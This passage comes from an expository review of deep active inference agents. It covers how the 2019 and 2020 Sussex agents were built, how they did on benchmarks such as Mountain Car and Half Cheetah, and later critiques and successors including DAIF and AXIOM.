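$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\mathcal N(m,1)\,\|\,\mathcal N(r^*,1)\right]=\tfrac12(r^*-m)^2.$$

FEEF averages this over the states the agent might reach, so a plan's extrinsic term at each step is

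$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12(r^*-m)^2\right]=\tfrac12\left(r^*-\mathbb{E}[m]\right)^2+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}[m].$$

With a maximum reward of 1, the penalty for a certain reward of 0.5 is 0.125. An even gamble between 0 and 1 has the same expected reward, but its expected penalty is 0.25. The agent therefore avoids risk, and would accept a certain reward as low as about 0.29 instead of the gamble. Risk aversion makes no difference in Mountain Car, where the only rewards are 0 and 1 and the penalty depends only on how likely the car is to miss the goal. It can matter for the running robot, whose reward varies continuously with its speed.

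The choice of $r^*$ also affects how much the agent explores. Raising a predicted reward from 0 to 0.1 lowers the cost by 0.095 if $r^*$ is 1, and by 0.995 if $r^*$ is 10. The information gain is the same in both cases, so a higher $r^*$ gives reward more weight relative to information gain.

Because the variance of the predicted reward is fixed, expected free energy (EFE) would rank the plans in the same order, so an agent using it with CEM would behave the same way.

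### How the 2019 agent differs

The 2019 agent also plans with CEM, but it represents uncertainty with a single Bayesian neural network instead of an ensemble. Each weight has its own Gaussian distribution, and the agent draws five sets of weights at a time to get different predictions. Training minimises variational free energy, which includes a penalty for weight distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian prior. Tschantz and colleagues chose this design for consistency with active inference, but they noted that small changes can make an ensemble Bayesian too.

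When this agent explores, its transition model has a fixed variance of one. The average entropy of the predictions is then the same for every plan, so the agent only needs to estimate the entropy of the averaged prediction.

The 2019 agent uses the predicted reward itself as the extrinsic term. This corresponds to a preference proportional to $e^r$, and it makes the agent indifferent between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of 0 or 1.

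| | 2019 agent | 2020 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Bayesian neural network, two layers of 500 units | Ensemble of two-layer networks, 400 hidden units |
| Random episodes at the start | 5 | 1 |
| Training before each new episode | 100 batches of 50 examples | 100 epochs, from scratch |
| Extrinsic term | Predicted reward | Half the squared shortfall |
| Planning horizon | 12 | 30 |
| Plans sampled per round | 1,000 | 700 |
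| Plans kept | 100 | 70 |
| Rounds | 10 | 7 |
| Predicted steps per action, for each network or set of weights | 120,000 | 147,000 |

For the 2019 agent's two control tasks, an inverted pendulum and a hopping robot, Tschantz and colleagues dropped the information gain and the distributions over weights. This left one ordinary network and a planner that maximised predicted reward. The agent also repeated each action three times, so a plan of 12 actions covered 36 steps of the simulation.

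The 2019 and 2020 agents see the full state of the environment and never use the information gain about hidden states. The general design from 2019 includes a network that infers hidden states from observations such as camera images, but the tested agent uses the observation directly as its state. Neither agent was therefore tested on a task like the mazes where a cue reveals which arm holds the reward.

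### What came from other model-based methods

Most of these parts already existed in model-based reinforcement learning. PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, combined an ensemble of transition models with CEM planning and predicted the outcome of a plan by passing samples through the ensemble. The 2020 agent does the same. It also learns to predict rewards, whereas PETS worked only with rewards that could be calculated directly from the state or observation. PlaNet, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, planned with CEM in a compressed state space learned from images. The general version of the 2019 design resembles PlaNet, and the repetition of actions in the control tasks is based on PlaNet.

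The closest precedent for the exploration term is MAX, by Pranav Shyam and colleagues, which also maximised expected information gain. Tschantz and colleagues adapted MAX's ensemble code for their 2020 release. They also followed MAX in predicting changes in state instead of the next state.

Tschantz and colleagues contrast both approaches with reactive exploration, in which an agent has to come across an informative state before it can learn that the state is worth visiting. The agent may then keep returning after it has nothing left to learn there, until it unlearns the habit. MAX avoided this by estimating information gain in advance, but it optimised its behaviour offline, whereas the Sussex agents replan at every step with their current model.

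The 2020 agent is close to PETS with a learned reward model, a squared-shortfall reward and an information gain term like that of MAX. Active inference provided a reason to combine reward and information gain in one score, but not a new kind of network or planner. In 2019, Tschantz and colleagues wrote that viewing model-based reinforcement learning through active inference "by itself offers little practical benefit". They expected more benefit from treating rewards as probabilities and exploration as part of a single objective.

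### Variants without full planning

An agent that plans from scratch at every step discards a lot of computation. A learned policy, a network that maps states directly to actions, chooses an action in one pass. In 2019 Tschantz and colleagues decided against a policy trained on past scores, because information gain changes as the agent learns and the old scores become outdated. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020), from the same group, combines a learned policy with planning. The two complement each other because planning can work as soon as the model is reasonably accurate, while a policy takes longer to train but then needs little computation to use.

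It is also possible to reward information gain without a transition model. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, replace the ensemble's disagreement with a count of how often the agent has taken an action in a given situation. After $N$ visits, the bonus is proportional to

$$\tanh^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}\right),$$

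which falls from 0.58 before the first visit to 0.01 after 99. For large $N$ it shrinks like $1/N$, in line with a known upper bound on information gain. Their agent, PRIME, has no preferences about outcomes and receives no task reward. It does have a penalty for unpredictable transitions, which is not part of standard EFE, so that it prefers calmer outcomes once it has little left to learn.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on two 10-by-10 grids. In one, which contains randomly moving butterflies, PRIME caught 3.47 per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker and 1.72 for an agent that sought disagreement within an ensemble. In the other, a maze with a single exit, PRIME reached the exit in 79 percent of episodes at its best, while the disagreement-seeking agent did so in 100 percent. An agent with a simpler bonus based on prediction error caught 3.26 butterflies per episode and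 reached the exit in 100 percent of episodes, so the results do not establish a clear advantage for PRIME. PRIME's success rate in the maze later fell to 4 percent, as expected of an agent that has no preference for the exit and has already explored the grid.

PRIME also includes an ensemble, but its networks predict future returns instead of states. Their disagreement fell to about $10^{-7}$, so the bonus depended entirely on the counts. Counting works on a small grid, where the agent often revisits the same squares. A robot with continuous states almost never returns to exactly the same state, so Furutanpey and Dustdar expect larger tasks to need either a learned estimate of how familiar a state is or disagreement between learned representations.

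## Benchmark results and their reception

Tschantz and colleagues tested their agents on seven simulated tasks in 2019 and 2020. The information gain term made a clear difference on one of them, Mountain Car. On the others, it made no clear difference, the researchers had switched it off, or they chose a baseline that could not show its effect. Later researchers have mostly judged the project by its practical gains over ordinary reinforcement learning, and have found few.

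### The 2019 tests

In 2019, Tschantz and colleagues tested exploration and control separately. They tested exploration on Mountain Car, plotting the combinations of position and velocity that each agent reached over 100 epochs (here, rounds of training followed by an episode). The active inference agent covered more of this space than two alternatives. One had the same model and planner but scored plans by predicted reward alone. The other, which they loosely called ε-greedy, also scored plans by reward but added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.3 to every action. The reward-only agent lacked only the active inference agent's information gain term, so the extra coverage must come from that term. The plots do not show how often the car reached the goal.

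The control tasks were an inverted pendulum, with three observed variables and one action, and a one-legged hopping robot, with fifteen variables and three actions. The baseline was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a model-free method that learns a policy and the value of actions together. Over five random seeds, the agent performed well on both tasks in under 100 epochs. The researchers stopped training it then because it had converged, while they ran DDPG for 1,500 epochs. They described the agent as an order of magnitude more sample-efficient than DDPG, meaning that it needed about a tenth of the experience or less.

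These two tests left out information gain and parameter uncertainty, so they compare a planner that maximises predicted reward with a model-free learner and do not evaluate expected free energy (EFE) as a whole. The planner's advantage was also not new. The group's 2020 paper lists several earlier model-based methods that needed far less experience than model-free ones. Sample efficiency also does not account for computation, and the planner needs far more of it than DDPG. The extra computation is worthwhile on a physical robot, where every trial takes time and causes wear, but less so in a fast simulator.

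No agent in the 2019 paper had to explore and earn reward at the same time. Tschantz and colleagues left that to future work and tested it in 2020.

### The 2020 tests

Tschantz and colleagues tested their agents on tasks with sparse, frequent or no rewards. On Mountain Car they ran 25 episodes of at most 200 steps, with five seeds. After one episode of random actions, the agent that minimised the free energy of the expected future (FEEF) reached optimal performance in a single trial and then kept reaching the goal. A reward-only agent with the same networks and planner failed on average. Over 20 episodes, the reward-only agent stayed within the region that random actions can reach, while the FEEF agent visited almost the whole state space.

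A third agent also failed on average. It combined the reward term with a bonus for transitions whose outcomes its networks predicted to be widely spread. This comparison favours information gain over predicted variance, but it does not test whether information gain protects against noise, which is the main theoretical reason to prefer it. Mountain Car's transitions are deterministic, so there was no noise to trap the variance-seeking agent.

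Cup Catch also gives a reward only at the goal. The agent must move a cup to catch a ball attached to it, and the task has eight state variables and two actions. All three agents reached their best performance in around 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggested that random actions are enough to catch the ball now and then, which leaves little for directed exploration to add. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the success of the reward-only agent. That success also shows that the difficulty of exploration depends on how likely an undirected agent is to find the reward by accident, not just on how sparse the reward is.

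Half Cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with seventeen state variables and six actions. It earns reward at every step, for forward speed in one version and for turning over in the other, with a penalty for large actions. After 100 episodes, the FEEF agent did substantially better on both versions than soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that maximises a combination of reward and randomness in its actions. The paper's text gives SAC's maximum reward as the reference value, but the figure caption gives its average, which would be easier to beat. In either case, 100 episodes is early in training for a model-free method, so the test shows faster learning but not a higher final level of performance. The comparison did not include a reward-only agent, so it cannot show whether information gain helped, hurt or had no effect.

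In Ant Maze, a four-legged robot explores a maze without any reward and is scored on the share of the maze it covers. Over 35 episodes and four seeds, the FEEF agent covered substantially more than an agent acting at random. Random actions are a weak baseline for a legged robot because they seldom produce walking, so almost any agent that plans its movements might beat them.

| Test | Baseline | Result | What the comparison isolates |
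|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car coverage, 2019 | Reward-only agent; the same with action noise | Wider coverage | Information gain |
| Pendulum and hopper, 2019 | DDPG | Strong performance in under 100 epochs; DDPG trained for 1,500 | Model-based planning, without information gain |
| Mountain Car, 2020 | Reward-only agent; variance-seeking agent | Solved in a single trial; baselines failed on average | Information gain, and its advantage over predicted variance |
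| Cup Catch, 2020 | Same two agents | No advantage | Information gain where random actions suffice |
| Half Cheetah running and flipping, 2020 | SAC after 100 episodes | Substantially higher reward | The whole model-based agent against early model-free learning |
| Ant Maze, 2020 | Random actions | More of the maze covered | Planned exploration of any kind |

Neither paper compared its agent with another published model-based agent. The obvious comparisons would have been with PETS on Half Cheetah and MAX in Ant Maze, the agents most similar to the 2020 agent. The results therefore show that an agent derived from active inference can learn such tasks, but not that the derivation produced a better agent than existing reinforcement learning agents.

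### Surveys and a failed reconstruction

Surveys treated the work as part of a wider effort to use neural networks in active inference agents. In 2022 Mazzaglia and colleagues concluded that active inference is infeasible in complex settings without scalable models, and that deep learning provides them. They expected findings from unsupervised learning, representation learning and reinforcement learning to advance active inference. In their account, ideas mostly pass from these fields to active inference, whereas the 2020 paper had presented active inference as a source of new ideas for reinforcement learning.

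Théophile Champion and colleagues were more critical in *Deconstructing deep active inference*. They reviewed eight approaches and found that none was a complete and definitive implementation. They required at least an encoder that infers hidden states from observations, a decoder that predicts observations, a transition network and a critic that estimates future scores. Most approaches lacked some of these parts or relied on restrictive assumptions. The review did not cover the work of Tschantz and colleagues, but their agents would also have failed this standard because they observed the full state and had no critic.

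Some of the problems were mismatches between mathematics and code. Millidge's 2019 agent has hidden states in its equations but none in its program. According to the first version of *Deconstructing deep active inference*, the program also appears to use squared prediction error where the equations have information gain. Noise can exploit a bonus based on squared prediction error. An agent by Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues treats the model's parameters as uncertain when it scores plans but as fixed weights when it learns. Its derivation also drops some of the dependence on those parameters without proof. The agent nevertheless solved the image task dSprites, though Champion's group struggled to reproduce its results in another environment.

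The reviewers then built their own agent and tested it on dSprites. The agent sees an image of a square, an ellipse or a heart and can move the shape up, down, left or right. Its task is to move squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. With occasional random actions during training, a version that maximised reward solved the task and scored 0.99. A version that minimised EFE, which differed only in the information-gain term, scored −0.02. The reviewers also trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then added a fraction of that term. Even one percent of it sharply reduced the reward.

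The EFE agent had learned to press "down" almost every time. Champion and colleagues trace this to how the program computes the term. For a predicted state distribution $p(s)$ and the belief after the observation $q(s)$, the agent minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(s)\,\|\,q(s)]-\psi r,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\psi$ sets its weight. The divergence has a plus sign, so the agent prefers actions whose outcomes it can already predict. By always going down, it becomes expert at predicting what going down does.

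Suppose the agent thinks two hidden states are equally likely, and expects an observation that will make it 90 percent sure of one or the other. The expected information gain is 0.37, which the usual formula for EFE subtracts. The program instead adds the divergence in the other direction, 0.51, so it penalizes an action that it should favor. This happens because the program replaces the posterior in the formula with the belief after one particular observation, but still averages over the states predicted beforehand.

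With the weight $\psi$ raised to 2,000 and more layers in the critic, the EFE agent scored 0.97, close to the 0.99 of its reward-only counterpart. It recovered because reward now outweighed the other term. The earlier failure does not contradict the Mountain Car result, because the Sussex agents seek information about the model's parameters and their information term has the correct sign. But it shows that programs described as minimising EFE can behave in opposite ways, so the success or failure of one is weak evidence about another.

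### The record in 2026

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), at the University of Southern Denmark, were harsher in *Distributional Active Inference*. They cite the 2020 Sussex paper among methods that have largely rederived exploration rules already known in reinforcement learning, such as information gain, and write that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL". They still think the theory is useful, but for a different reason, namely that a brain, or an agent with little computing power, has to group similar situations together to plan.

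Their agent, DAIF, therefore does not model the environment's transitions. It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole spread of possible returns, not only the average. An encoder maps each state and action to a distribution over these predictions, so the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to others with similar consequences.

The derivation behind DAIF departs from the one in the Sussex papers at an important point. Akgül and colleagues treat the agent's preferences as an intervention that replaces the distribution of observations from outside. Once it has been replaced, an observation carries no information about the hidden states, and the posterior over those states drops out of the score for plans. In the notation used for EFE, the prior over plans becomes

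$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}[\ln\tilde p(o)]\right),$$

which contains only the extrinsic term. They present this as a simplification of the standard objective. But an agent with this prior has no reason to prefer looking at a hidden state over staying put when it likes all observations equally.

Akgül and colleagues tested DAIF on 19 control environments: soft robots in EvoGym, and jointed bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), controlled either from state variables or from raw images. They ranked the agents in every run, with 1 as the best rank. The average ranks for final return were:

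| Suite | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoGym, 7 environments | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | not run |
| DMC, 7 environments | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | not run |
| DMC from images, 5 environments | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

DTD3 is the most informative baseline because it is DAIF without the component derived from active inference. DAIF ranked above it in all three suites but took about 12 percent more computing time. However, ranks do not show how large a lead is, and DAIF performed about as well as the best alternative in the environments where it brought no improvement.

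DAIF succeeded using a different part of active inference from the one Tschantz and colleagues had promoted. Akgül and colleagues state that it has no explicit EFE objective and no separate information gain term. It explores by adding noise to its actions, helped by uncertainty in its estimates of the return. Its results support learning a compact representation of returns, but do not show whether planning for information would have helped.

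The table also shows how much the baselines have changed. In 2019 and 2020 the Sussex group compared its agents with DDPG and SAC on bodies with at most seventeen state variables. The 2026 comparison includes a distributional successor to SAC (DSAC), a method designed for exploration (DRND) and one designed for control from images (DrQ-v2), and one of its tasks requires a simulated dog to keep running at speed. A lead over SAC on Half Cheetah after 100 episodes is no longer evidence of competitive performance. All four baselines in the 2026 study are model-free, so it too lacks a comparison with a modern model-based agent such as those in the Dreamer family, which learn policies inside a learned model.

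### Millidge's change of mind

Millidge, who wrote the 2020 code with Tschantz, also became more sceptical. In his 2021 thesis he credited active inference with better exploration. By 2024 he thought the theory was very close to reinforcement learning and saw no clear practical benefit in it.

Part of his reasoning is that "scaling" had meant replacing tables with neural networks. Tables had kept the early agents small, but the theory never required them. With neural networks, the agents performed much like other deep reinforcement learning agents. On this view, the Sussex results were a success for neural networks and planning, and there was no reason to expect active inference to add much.

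Exploration was the remaining candidate for a distinctive benefit, and here he drew on his own work on the objective. Information gain does not follow from minimising free energy alone, so a designer who wants it has to choose to include it. A reinforcement learning researcher can do the same by adding an exploration bonus where a task needs one, and the agent then behaves the same way whatever its designer believes about free energy. The Mountain Car result is consistent with this. It shows that information gain is valuable on that task, and any agent with the same information-gain term and planner should benefit.

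Defenders of active inference can reply that a theory may be useful even if its algorithms could have been written without it. One of the two reasons Tschantz and colleagues gave is that a single objective covers both seeking reward and seeking information, which might lead to new ways of balancing them. The balance then depends on a probability model, so the agent could in principle learn it from data.

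Their other reason is that a distribution over observations can express more than a single number to be maximised. An animal needs to keep its temperature within a range, for example, and may have to regulate salt and water at the same time. An agent could also learn such a distribution from examples of good behaviour. A reward function can penalise distance from a target too, so the advantage is more in convenience and ease of learning than in what can be expressed. The 2020 tests did not examine this advantage, because they used a preference for the maximum reward, which amounts to maximising reward. A fair test would need tasks with several target values, or preferences that the agent has to infer.

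### AXIOM and structured models

Even after his change of mind, Millidge thought it promising to combine more advanced methods of Bayesian inference with models that have more built-in structure than a general neural network. Tschantz has pursued this direction at VERSES AI. *AXIOM* (2025), which he wrote with Conor Heins, Toon Van de Maele and others, describes an agent that learns simple video games from pixels without neural networks or gradient descent.

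AXIOM assumes from the start that a scene consists of objects, and divides the work among four mixture models, each of which explains data as coming from one of several components:

- A slot model assigns every pixel to an object with a position, a colour and a size.
- An identity model groups objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to the next.
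- A transition model holds a shared library of simple motions, such as falling or moving left, each of them a linear function of the object's current state.
- A recurrent model predicts which motion comes next, and whether a reward follows, from the action, the object's type and its distance from the nearest other object.

When a ball approaches a paddle, the transition model continues its straight flight until the recurrent model detects a combination of type and distance that has led to a bounce before. The recurrent model then switches the ball to a different linear motion. If no existing motion fits the observed movement, AXIOM adds a component, and from time to time it merges redundant ones. Unlike the 2020 agent, AXIOM learns from one frame at a time and does not store old experience for repeated training.

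AXIOM's developers also built the benchmark, Gameworld 10k, which has ten games with single-coloured shapes and gives an agent 10,000 steps to learn each one. They report that AXIOM outperforms popular deep reinforcement learning methods within that limit, with fewer parameters and less computation. The games closely match AXIOM's assumptions, since each consists of a few objects that move on continuous paths and occasionally interact. AXIOM therefore starts with the right kind of model, while the other agents must discover it from limited data. This advantage is intended, but the results do not show how AXIOM would cope with textured images or with a body like Half Cheetah's. The developers acknowledge that they have not deployed it on control tasks as complicated as those typical of reinforcement learning.

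In the standard agent, the recurrent model learns how close two objects must be before they affect each other, so nobody has to supply this distance. When the developers instead fixed the distance by hand and tuned it for each game, the agent earned more reward in most of them.

AXIOM keeps distributions over its parameters, so it can include information gain when it chooses actions, as the Sussex agents did. But the AXIOM paper attributes the agent's fast learning mainly to prior knowledge about objects. The paper also describes earlier applications of active inference as typically confined to small tasks with carefully designed priors. *Scaling active inference* had set out to remove that limit more than five years earlier.
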